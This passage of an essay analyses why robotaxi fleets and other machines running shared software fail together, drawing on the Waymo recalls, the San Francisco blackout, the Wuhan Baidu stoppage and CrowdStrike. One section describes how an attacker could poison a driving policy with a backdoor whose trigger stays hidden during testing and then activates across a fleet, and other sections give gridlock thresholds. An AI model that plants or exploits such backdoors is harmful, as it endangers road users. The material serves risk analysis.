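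Road layout and vehicle defects also link human failures. A badly marked junction can mislead drivers for years, although those crashes cluster in place more than in time. A defect in a popular car model is much closer to the robotaxi case, because thousands of drivers have the same faulty part. If the part fails through wear, the failures will be scattered over months or years. A software fault that arrives through a wireless update could appear in many human-driven cars on the same day, but the shared cause would then be the car's software rather than something the drivers had in common.

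### The difference between people and copies

Waymo's construction-zone recall allows a rough comparison. Its thirteen events fell on only three of the 38 days from the first to the last. The daily count averaged 0.34, with a variance about 5.4 times the mean.

That ratio is not far above Catalonia's 3.1, but it comes from a group of only 3,871 vehicles, compared with seven million people in Catalonia. It implies a ρ of about 1 in 900, thousands of times the Catalan figure. With the Catalan ρ, the number of crashes among 3,871 randomly chosen residents would have a variance only about 0.1% higher than if their crashes were independent.

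Thirteen events are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison also favours premise 5, because the recall concerns a single defect, which may have been noticed partly because its events clustered, while the Catalan data cover all kinds of crashes. The Waymo events were also wrong turns into roadworks rather than collisions. Even if a fairer comparison made the several-thousandfold gap much smaller, failures could still be much more closely correlated among copies of the policy than among human drivers.

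The reason for the gap is easier to defend than any estimate of its size. In the Catalan data, a resident's chance of being in a crash on a given summer day was about 9 in a million. A heat wave raised the overall crash rate by about 3%, so the chance stayed at about 9 in a million. By contrast, a corrupted update can raise the chance of failure under its activation condition from almost zero to 50% or 90% on every machine that has installed it.

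Nothing comparable changes the behavior of all human drivers overnight. A new traffic law or a clock change takes effect for everyone on one date, but people hear about it at different times, respond differently, and keep most of their driving habits. Premise 5 therefore holds in the comparative form required for the argument.

### What a fleet's miles can prove

Correlation also affects how much a company can learn from a record without failures. Copies make learning easier in one respect, since a thousand copies that drive 20,000 miles each provide 20 million miles of evidence about the same policy, while a thousand human drivers with the same mileage provide only 20,000 miles of evidence about any one of them.

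But the vehicles share one policy, so those 20 million miles are not separate trials. Suppose nothing fails in the fleet of 1,000 vehicles described above for 100 days, or 100,000 vehicle-days. If each vehicle had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, this record would be practically impossible, so the operator could rule out a failure rate that high. If the failures came from one shared cause with the same daily probability, the same record would have a 90% chance of occurring, because 100 days give only 100 trials of the shared cause, however many vehicles are on the road.

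A standard approximation for the number of independent vehicles that a correlated fleet is worth, when estimating an average failure rate, is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5, 1,000 vehicles provide about as much information as two independent vehicles. With a ρ of 0.001, they provide as much as about 500. A company therefore learns less from adding vehicles in one city on one sunny day than the growing mileage suggests, and it learns nothing about a condition that none of the vehicles has met.

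Well-known calculations of how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety leave out correlated failure. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that the vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. At the human rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving that far without a death is 5%. The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with the same risk.

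In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used conservative Bayesian inference to study how much other evidence could reduce this distance. An assessor starts with a limited belief, for example 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple, well-tested safety system backs up the learned one. Many probability distributions fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer, so that unjustified assumptions don't improve the result.

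If the starting confidence in that goal is 90%, it takes 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the human benchmark. If the starting confidence is 10%, it takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure. These results still assume that the miles are independent.

In a later paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, two members of that team dropped the assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used a model with two unknown numbers: x, the chance that a given mile ends in failure, and λ, the chance that a failure in one mile is followed by a failure in the next. The correlation between successive miles is

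(λ − x) / (1 − x)

If λ equals x, the miles are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures and successes both tend to come in runs. An assessor doesn't need to know λ, but must state how likely the miles are to be positively correlated.

After n miles without a failure, the least confidence that the assessor can justify in a failure rate below b is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)ⁿ + δ(1 − b)]

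Here ε is the engineering goal, θ is the initial confidence that the vehicle meets it, and δ is the initial confidence that the miles are positively correlated. The formula applies when δ is no larger than 1 − θ. Its denominator covers three possible explanations for a clean record. The vehicle may meet the engineering goal. It may be no better than the required limit b, with independent failures, and have been lucky so far. Or it may be no better than b, with miles so strongly correlated that they all turn out the same way. More clean miles make the second explanation less plausible but not the third, because a perfectly correlated system that succeeds once keeps succeeding.

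Salako and Zhao show how much a small doubt about independence can matter, using a general software example with 100,000 tests and no failures. An assessor who assumed independence could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 4.7 in 100,000. With a doubt of only 0.35%, the best available limit was 1 in 10.

For autonomous vehicles, their example sets the required limit at one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, and the goal at one per 10 billion. They found that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence in the vehicle rises at first as it accumulates clean miles, but eventually falls. With Zhao and colleagues' slightly different figures, the formula gives the same 69 million miles when there is no doubt about independence. The requirement rises to about 82 million miles with 1% doubt, 100 million with 2% and 207 million with 4%. With 5%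 doubt, no number of clean miles is enough for 95% confidence.

A company could fairly object that these worst cases are too harsh. The formula treats any positive correlation as if it might be total, while a real fleet's miles lie somewhere between independence and total correlation. An assessor with independent reasons to rule out total correlation, such as tests in deliberately varied conditions, could justify more confidence. A few failures can also rule it out, because a system whose miles all turn out the same way cannot have a record of both failures and successes. Confidence can then approach certainty if the assessor did not begin with too strong a belief in correlation. However, each failure still adds a great deal to the required distance, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones.

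The model also assumes that each mile depends only on the mile before. In a fleet, many vehicles drive at once, so there is no single next mile, and a storm can affect 500 of them at the same moment. A better model would include correlation between vehicles as well as between successive miles. Still, the model shows that a long clean record can have either an innocent explanation or a worrying one, and that more of the same miles may not show which is correct.

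### Old miles and new versions

The calculations so far assume that the policy stays the same. After an update, the old miles are indirect evidence about the new version, because the previous version drove them. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many new miles would make up for this.

In one example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor began 90% confident that it met its engineering goal. The company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles to meet the human benchmark. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed.

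The last figure is correct despite the assessor's extra evidence, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied to A. For B, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than A. A very long clean record for A can even increase the distance that B has to drive. Past a certain point, the record is evidence that A is extraordinarily safe, and the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is that B has lost that safety.

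A fleet of 3,800 vehicles averaging 150 miles per vehicle per day would take about a month to drive 19 million miles and ten months to drive 170 million. Waymo replaced the software that had the school-bus defect after eleven weeks. A company that releases versions at that pace can collect the smaller amount of evidence before the next release, but not the larger.

Vehicles drove the old miles with earlier versions of the policy, so those miles are evidence for the new version's safety only on the assumption that the new version is no worse. A corrupted update makes that assumption false. If the company bases its confidence on average test scores, a poisoned policy that scores normally could leave it just as confident.

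Some evidence from before an update may still apply afterward. Zhao and colleagues discuss vehicles with a separate safety system that does not use machine learning and can, for instance, bring the vehicle to a safe stop. If the company leaves that system unchanged, the system's past performance remains relevant. But a new driving model can make different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

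## When the same defect causes failures at the same time

According to premise 3, many copies of a policy can meet the activation condition at nearly the same time. Whether they do depends mostly on the condition itself.

A formula for the correlation makes this precise. Let P be the chance that a vehicle meets the activation condition on a given day. P can differ from day to day, and its average is p. As before, d is the chance that a vehicle misbehaves once it meets the condition. If vehicles meet the condition separately on any one day, the correlation between two of them is

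ρ = d · Var(P) / (p(1 − dp))

where Var(P), the variance of P, measures how much P changes between days. If P is the same every day, Var(P) is zero and so is ρ. In that case every vehicle has the same defect, yet their failures are independent.

In the earlier example of 3,800 vehicles, three or four displayed the defect on an average day. If P never changes, ten or more vehicles fail on about one day a year. If P is instead zero on 364 days and 36.5% on the remaining day, the expected yearly total is the same, but about 1,250 vehicles fail on that one day and ρ is about 0.33.

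Five incidents show how machines can fail at or nearly at the same time. Some involved a fault in driving software, while others involved the back end, meaning the operator's central computers and the staff who work with them.

| What the machines had in common | Incident | Scale | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scene | Towed pickup in Phoenix, December 2023 | 2 cars | a few minutes |
| A recurring type of scene | Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, autumn 2025 | 12 citations | 51 days |
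| An outside event | San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | 11 hours |
| A back end | Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, March 2026 | about 80 to 200 cars | one evening |
| An update | CrowdStrike's faulty file, July 2024 | about 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes |

### One scene: a towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup through Phoenix, with the pickup angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo vehicle hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo vehicle had a passenger, and Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports minor damage and no injuries.

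The company found that its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. A vehicle usually moves in the direction it points, but not when a tow truck is pulling it backwards.

If one human driver had misjudged the pickup, the next would have been only a little more likely to do the same, because all they shared was a confusing scene. The Waymo vehicles also shared a policy, so the first collision made a second much more likely for any of them that came up behind the pickup. The recall covered 444 vehicles, but few of them could have been on that road during those minutes. A cluster of failures that depends on one scene can't be larger than the number of fleet vehicles that pass it. It can grow if the scene lasts longer, as the closed freeway ramps did in Phoenix in 2026.

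### A recurring scene: stopped school buses

Every driverless Waymo vehicle had the school-bus defect for weeks, and the condition that activated it occurred in many places, but the failures came a few at a time.

According to Waymo's recall report, the defect arose from a change to how the software predicted what other road users would do. The change came in the release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo vehicle waiting for a school bus as an obstruction. Older features, designed to keep vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, then made it drive on, although they had not caused this behaviour before the release.

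The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. That is about one every four days, or one for every 13,000 days of driving by a single vehicle. The true number of violations was higher, since the first known event led to no citation. None of them involved a collision.

School buses stop on many streets every school day, but usually without a Waymo vehicle nearby, so P was low and probably fairly steady from one school day to the next. The failures looked almost independent when counted by the day, but they clustered within the year because one release had introduced the behaviour in several cities within weeks. An emergency service would hardly notice one violation every four days, but a regulator comparing this autumn with the last one would notice the increase. NHTSA opened its inquiry after a media report of a Waymo vehicle that passed a bus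 in Atlanta on 22 September.

Waymo finished sending out a targeted fix on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said the changes made its vehicles better than human drivers in such situations, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But the violations continued. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March.

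The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives somewhat different totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

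So violations that look alike to a bystander can have different causes. Attributing them all to one defect would exaggerate how strongly the shared policy links them. It would also hide another link, which is that vehicles in many cities depend on the same remote staff and their instructions.

Five human drivers also passed that bus while it was stopped, four of them before the Waymo vehicle did, so human errors can evidently coincide at a single scene too. Austin has reported thousands of such violations in one school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. These totals don't show which group is more likely to break the law, because they don't include how many buses each group encountered. They do show that the robotaxi violations stood out because of their common origin rather than their number.

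### An outside event: the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. The activation condition, an unlit traffic light, therefore appeared at many junctions on the same day.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the vehicle also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can safely go, and waits for an answer. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

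Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the vehicles had few problems. Around 3 p.m., the company began calling some of them back because its own depots had lost power. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Some vehicles waited at dark junctions for a reply. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

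Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area, about 27% of the 3,067 listed in the school-bus recall. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per vehicle. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, almost twice as many vehicles as Waymo had in the area, so it probably counted stops as vehicles. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's 96% figure.

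Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the vehicles would have made fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. Identical copies of the software did not all behave the same way in the same blackout, because conditions differed between junctions and it requested confirmation only some of the time.

What linked the vehicles was the queue for remote staff. Suppose five agents each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer ten a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, the wait stays short. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes about six minutes to reach an agent. A 50% rise in requests has turned a brief pause into a long stop. (These numbers are invented. At a city hearing in March, company representatives declined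 to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, according to SFCTA.)

The blackout was a common cause because it made many vehicles send requests. The queue then caused a cascade, as each waiting vehicle lengthened the wait for the others. A second cascade occurred on the streets. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles before others could move. The commentary adds that this may be difficult if the company handles each vehicle as a separate case.

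Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for any one vehicle. Waymo adopted the practice during its early deployment, and it had worked during smaller outages. Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began.

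That distinction is fair, but every vehicle's software was built to request confirmation. Human drivers met the same dark signals, and many got stuck in the same gridlock, but they did not need an answer from a central office before crossing. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters in a report carried by Cyprus Mail that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

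Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there send fewer of them. Both measures should reduce how much vehicles' requests delay one another in the queue. But the blackout marking is also a new central input to the whole fleet, and an error in it could affect every vehicle in the marked area.

### A back end: the Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan

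In San Francisco, slow responses from the back end held up vehicles that were otherwise working. In Wuhan, on 31 March 2026, the back end may itself have stopped vehicles belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

Traffic police began to receive reports of motionless vehicles at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). They had stopped on main roads and elevated highways, some of them in the middle lane. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times) reports that one passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes, but that nobody came. The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Other vehicles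 hit some of the stopped cars from behind. Police reported no injuries.

Estimates of how many cars stopped range from 80 to 200. A traffic police officer said at least 100, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Chinese news site ifeng gives 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), and the car news site Carscoops gives as many as 200. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so at most about a fifth of the local fleet stopped on the road. Others may have been parked, or the fault may have reached only part of the fleet.

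There are three accounts of the cause. The next morning, the police announced a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said they were still investigating. They did not specify in their statement which system had failed. In mid-July, the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times still described the finding as provisional (김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*). The police do not appear to have published a final finding.

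ifeng attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the vehicles and Baidu's cloud computers. On this account, the loss triggered a minimal-risk stop, the stop a driverless vehicle makes when its software judges that it cannot safely go on, and the vehicles stopped where they were. The article names no source for this explanation.

Carscoops cites one unnamed source who claims that Baidu's engineers had sent the vehicles a command to stop and collect data on the spot. If so, the connection was working and the vehicles carried out the command.

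The police finding is vague. It fits a lost connection but could also loosely describe a mistaken command. Neither of the more detailed accounts is well sourced. The lost connection is perhaps easier to believe because it requires only a common technical fault and an overcautious response, but that is a weak reason to prefer it. Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* appeared in April.

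Both detailed accounts describe a common-cause failure, in which something central stopped many vehicles at once. Either could be true without a defect in how the learned policy drives. If the vehicles stopped because they lost their connection, they need a safer way to keep driving or pull over without it. If they stopped because of a command, Baidu needs to limit how many vehicles one command can stop at a time.

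The incident also exposed a problem with minimal-risk stops. Chinese media, whose analysis 김 summarises, pointed out that such a stop may be right for one car but can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together. Developers usually judge a stop by its effect on the vehicle and the people near it, so they can miss the effect of a hundred vehicles stopping at once.

### The permit freeze and the draft standard

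China's regulators treated the stoppage as a problem for the whole industry. The transport, industry and public security ministries and the Cyberspace Administration met with eight autonomous driving companies and demanded a "comprehensive self-inspection", according to a Nikkei Asia report that Carscoops cites. Three agencies also met with officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their safety monitoring.

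In April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for vehicles that drive without human intervention. According to The Star, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Existing services could continue, except Baidu's in Wuhan, which stopped during the investigation. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally.

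The freeze lasted until July. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxis were authorised again after several months. Reports about Wuhan itself conflict. ifeng wrote on 9 July that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks, while 김 wrote on 15 July that Baidu was resuming service in stages.

A mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems may be a more lasting response. Its drafters completed a version for approval on 16 June. According to ifeng, if a vehicle's connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the standard requires the vehicle to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its local system and not leave the problem to remote staff.

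This rule addresses the possibility that the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their connection. It would also be relevant to San Francisco, where vehicles waited at junctions for answers that came late. But it would not help if a command stopped the Wuhan cars, because a vehicle that can drive without a connection will still obey a valid command sent over one.

The risk also depends heavily on which strategies regulators accept as reasonable when a vehicle loses its connection. If every vehicle's local system responds by stopping the vehicle in its lane, a widespread network fault would still block the roads. Requiring vehicles to leave the lane first would do more to prevent another incident like the one in Wuhan, although on an elevated road they may have nowhere to go.

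### An update: CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file listing patterns of activity for Falcon to look for. The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

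The underlying defect was five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a version of Falcon released in February. For one type of check, the software's definitions specified 21 pieces of information, but its code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the earlier files accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the software never tried to read it.

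One part of the July file required a particular value in the twenty-first position of a list that held only twenty. The next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of communication between programs, Falcon tried to read past the end of the list and crashed. Because that part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

So the update created the condition that triggered a defect already present on every computer with that version of Falcon. In the school-bus release, new predictions similarly made older features harmful. A developer who checks only what changed can miss this kind of failure, because the harm comes from how the new part interacts with the old.

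The condition for a crash was also routine. In the formula, P quickly rose from zero to nearly one on every vulnerable computer that received the file. Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

The file contained no learned model, and the company states that files of this type are separate from its AI models, so the incident is not evidence of how learned policies fail. But it shows how quickly a central update can cause the same failure on millions of machines, without a storm or blackout to make the failures coincide. A robotaxi policy that misread every green light after an update would be a comparable case.

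### Defects that pass the tests and still cause clusters

A defect that appears under common conditions can cause an enormous number of failures at once, but it is easy to find before release. For example, the first test drive would reveal that a policy misread every green light. CrowdStrike released its defective file because it relied on a faulty validation program and on tests from March. All twelve automated test cases for this type of check had accepted any value in the twenty-first position. A test of the new file on one Windows computer should have exposed the defect, and the company has since begun to test every new file of this type before release.

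Defects triggered only by rare conditions are harder to find, but most cause only scattered failures. A backwards pickup is so unusual that testers may never think of it, but for the same reason, many vehicles are unlikely to meet one on the same day.

The remaining conditions almost never occur but affect many machines when they do, such as a citywide blackout, an earthquake, a flood or a failure of the mobile network. Ordinary test drives are unlikely to include them, but a developer can simulate them. Waymo had designed its vehicles to handle dark traffic signals, but it had not prepared for the number of requests that reached its remote staff at once. Testers would have had to simulate the fleet and the staff together to find that problem, because a vehicle tested alone would have done well.

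The five incidents support premise 3 unevenly. When the fault was in driving software, the failures were few or spread out (two contacts with a pickup, and a dozen citations over seven weeks). The large clusters of failures came from a shortage of remote staff, a central fault or command, and a file unrelated to driving. The incidents are good evidence that machines with a shared dependency can fail together, but weaker evidence that a corrupted driving policy would cause failures on the same scale.

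The blackout gives an idea of what such a policy could do. Suppose an update had given Waymo's vehicles a dangerous defect, which they did not actually have, that made them cross a dark junction without giving way one time in ten. On a normal day hardly anyone would have noticed, because few signals are dark. On 20 December the vehicles crossed dark junctions more than 7,000 times, so the defect would have caused about 700 failures in one city, unless the company had suspended service sooner.

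### What an attacker adds

None of these five incidents was data poisoning. The pickup and school-bus incidents came from errors in Waymo's software and, in one case, from an agent's wrong answer. A fire started the San Francisco blackout. CrowdStrike's chief executive said the company had not suffered a cyberattack. The cause of the Wuhan incident is still unsettled, but none of the three accounts involves altered training data. The incidents therefore add nothing to the laboratory evidence that poisoning works, but they are relevant because a poisoned policy could fail in the same patterns.

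An accidental defect activates under whatever conditions the developer happened to handle wrongly, so many machines fail together only if an event happens to expose them to those conditions at the same time. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the activation condition. In the experiments on poisoned policies, the researchers chose a cup, an unusual word or a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, but they could have chosen something that many machines would encounter at once.

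The attacker wants P in the formula to stay at zero while the developer tests the policy and then to jump on a chosen day. Such a defect is hard to find in advance and affects many machines once it appears, two properties that rarely go together in accidental defects.

An attacker's cue still has to reach the machines. An object on a street corner can affect only the vehicles that pass it, as was true of the pickup in Phoenix. To affect hundreds of vehicles within minutes, an attacker would need something that appears in many places at once, such as a new advertisement on digital billboards. For robots that take written instructions, the cue could be a word. If one central system sends instructions to every robot in a warehouse company, a single message containing that word could reach all of them in the same second. These scenarios are extrapolations, since the experiments described earlier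 tested individual machines or simulations, not a whole fleet.

An attacker who chooses the cue can also choose the situation in which the machine fails, and the situation made a great difference in Kalra and colleagues' racing game. The attacker might pick a cue that vehicles see only at busy junctions, or wait for an evening when emergency services are already overloaded.

However, the defect is harder to keep hidden when more vehicles carry it. The attacker has to put the cue into the training data long before the chosen day, so the cue must be something the attacker can predict or control. It must also stay rare until then, or a vehicle may reveal the defect early. Similar objects can also trigger the defect, as the yellow bicycle sometimes did in *BadDreamer*. A fleet of thousands of vehicles would encounter many yellow objects while the attacker waited, and an alert operator could investigate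 any odd behaviour.

An attacker who gained control of the back end could avoid this difficulty. If the unnamed source is right about Wuhan, one command from Baidu's own engineers stopped as many as 200 cars. A hostile command could do the same without poisoned data or a hidden cue. Defences against poisoning would not help, because the policy itself would be sound.

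## Whether harm that comes all at once is worse

Suppose two fleets each injure 100 people over ten years, one on separate days and the other on a single evening. A critic of premise 4 would say the second fleet's record is no worse, so a regulator should compare the expected totals and ignore the timing.

The critic is right that equal harm is equally bad, but premise 4 is about equal numbers of failures, which can do unequal amounts of harm. Someone who waits four hours for an ambulance because a hundred other people need one is worse off than someone who waits ten minutes. The premise requires only that failures make each other worse, so people can accept it without caring more about a disaster than about its victims.

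### When failures compete for the same help

Tow trucks, remote staff, ambulances and road space are all limited. Suppose a city's recovery crews can clear ten stalled robotaxis an hour, one after another. A car that stalls alone blocks its lane for six minutes. If n cars stall together, the last one waits n times as long, and together they block lanes for

n(n + 1) / 20 hours

Ten cars block lanes for 5.5 hours in total and a hundred cars for 505 hours, so ten times as many cars do about ninety times as much harm. For large numbers, the harm grows roughly with the square of the number of cars.

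Suppose that in the earlier fleet of 1,000 vehicles, with one expected failure a day, the harm on a day with n failures is n². The expected daily harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. If the failures are independent, this is about 1 + 1 = 2. If a shared cause stops all 1,000 vehicles with a probability of 0.001 a day, it is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The shared cause makes the expected harm about 500 times greater, although the expected number of failures is the same.

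If harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, the difference disappears. The table adds two other possibilities.

| Harm from n failures in a day | Expected daily harm, independent failures | Expected daily harm, shared cause | Shared cause compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 0.77 | 0.03 | about 1/24 |
| n | 1 | 1 | equal |
| n^1.5 | 1.4 | 32 | 23 times worse |
| n² | 2 | 1,000 | 500 times worse |

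Clustering can also reduce harm, as the first row shows. A second robotaxi that stalls in a street the first has already blocked adds little to the delay.

Harm does not always grow with the square of the number of cars stopped. Crews from neighbouring towns can help, and some cars need no crew, like most of those that stopped in the San Francisco blackout. If one remote command can restart every car, the harm is closer to proportional to the number stopped.

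Other shortages begin only when failures pass a threshold. If a city can handle nine failures a day, the shortage starts with the tenth and grows with each one after that. Independent failures in the hypothetical fleet would almost never reach ten in a day, so almost all the harm from shortages would come from shared causes.

### Disabled vehicles in Manhattan

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many vehicles would have to stop at once to break up Manhattan's street network. The paper is about hacking, but its model begins when the vehicles stop, so it applies equally to a faulty update.

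The team first simulated a three-lane road, stopped some of the vehicles at random and let the rest steer around them. In about 85% of the simulations, traffic came to a complete halt. The reason was geometric. A road closes when stopped vehicles in neighbouring lanes stand so close together that no car can pass between them. For a two-lane road, the chance that this happens is

B = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^((Lk)²)

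where L is the length of the road, k is the number of stopped vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and s is the smallest gap a car can use, which the team set at 14 metres. The square bracket is the chance that one particular pair of stopped vehicles leaves enough room. The exponent is the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of stopped vehicles.

On a one-kilometre road, the formula gives a 3% chance of closure with one stopped vehicle in each lane, 11% with two, 64% with six and 98% with twelve. The chance rises steeply at first and then levels off, because extra stopped vehicles make no difference once the road is closed. The formula closely matched the simulations, and it also matched tests in which the team took recorded positions of real traffic and picked vehicles to stop.

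The researchers then closed streets at random on a map of Manhattan, using the probability for each street's length and number of lanes. At about 13 stopped vehicles per kilometre of lane, the network broke into pieces, and many junctions lost their connection to hospitals and fire stations. That is about 10% of the vehicles Manhattan's roads can hold, or 30% of those on the road in medium traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), an account of the published study, reports that stopping 20% of cars during rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and that stopping 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

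Human error and the robotaxi stoppages so far have both blocked far too few roads at once to disconnect much of Manhattan's street network. In simulations, more than 95% of the network stayed connected with 2,500 or fewer stopped vehicles, although in one run 2,500 vehicles closed over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at the same time. At most about 200 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, and 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected part of San Francisco during the blackout.

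A fault in an ordinary car brand could be more dangerous to a whole city. The four largest manufacturers each account for around 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. The team estimates that disabling one manufacturer's vehicles at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of causing citywide disruption, and that disabling two manufacturers' vehicles would make it nearly certain. If 20 separate communication networks each served 5% of connected vehicles, an attack on one network would have less than a 10% chance of causing citywide disruption.

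The model is a snapshot in which each street is either open or closed. It leaves out queues that spread into other streets, so Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, expects that fewer stopped cars would be enough. It also leaves out drivers and crews who push cars aside, which would reduce the disruption. No comparable event has happened, so nobody can check the threshold against experience. The team makes no claim about how likely such an attack is.

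In *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, Vivek (2020) added the missing traffic queues. On a small simulated grid, closing one street at first affected about 6% of routes, but the queue spilled into neighbouring streets until it filled the grid. Boston was fragile because almost 80% of morning routes pass through the most important 5% of its junctions. If an attacker closed important junctions, stopped traffic would fill half of the city's road space within two to four hours.

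The real process would probably be slower, because the calculation adds every driver who meets a blockage to the jam, as if nobody turned back, and keeps new trips coming at the rush-hour rate. Still, how long vehicles stay in place clearly matters as well as how many there are. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues also found in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* that even a low share of disabled vehicles causes serious gridlock if enough time passes. Ten robotaxis that block major junctions all afternoon could do more harm than a hundred that restart after five minutes.

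### Why insurers need independent losses

Clustering can be expensive even when it makes no single loss larger. Insurers set premiums in advance and rely on the law of large numbers, under which the average of many losses tends to be close to the expected loss. This works well only if the losses are mostly independent.

A hailstorm can dent thousands of cars in one afternoon, while most crashes have little to do with each other, so hail claims vary more from year to year than crash claims. In *Connected and autonomous vehicle injury loss events*, Shannon, Jannusch and colleagues (2021) calculated how much yearly claims for German passenger cars varied between 2005 and 2018. Liability claims typically varied by about 7% for property damage and 8% for injuries. Claims for storms and hail varied by 52%, and claims for floods by 55%.

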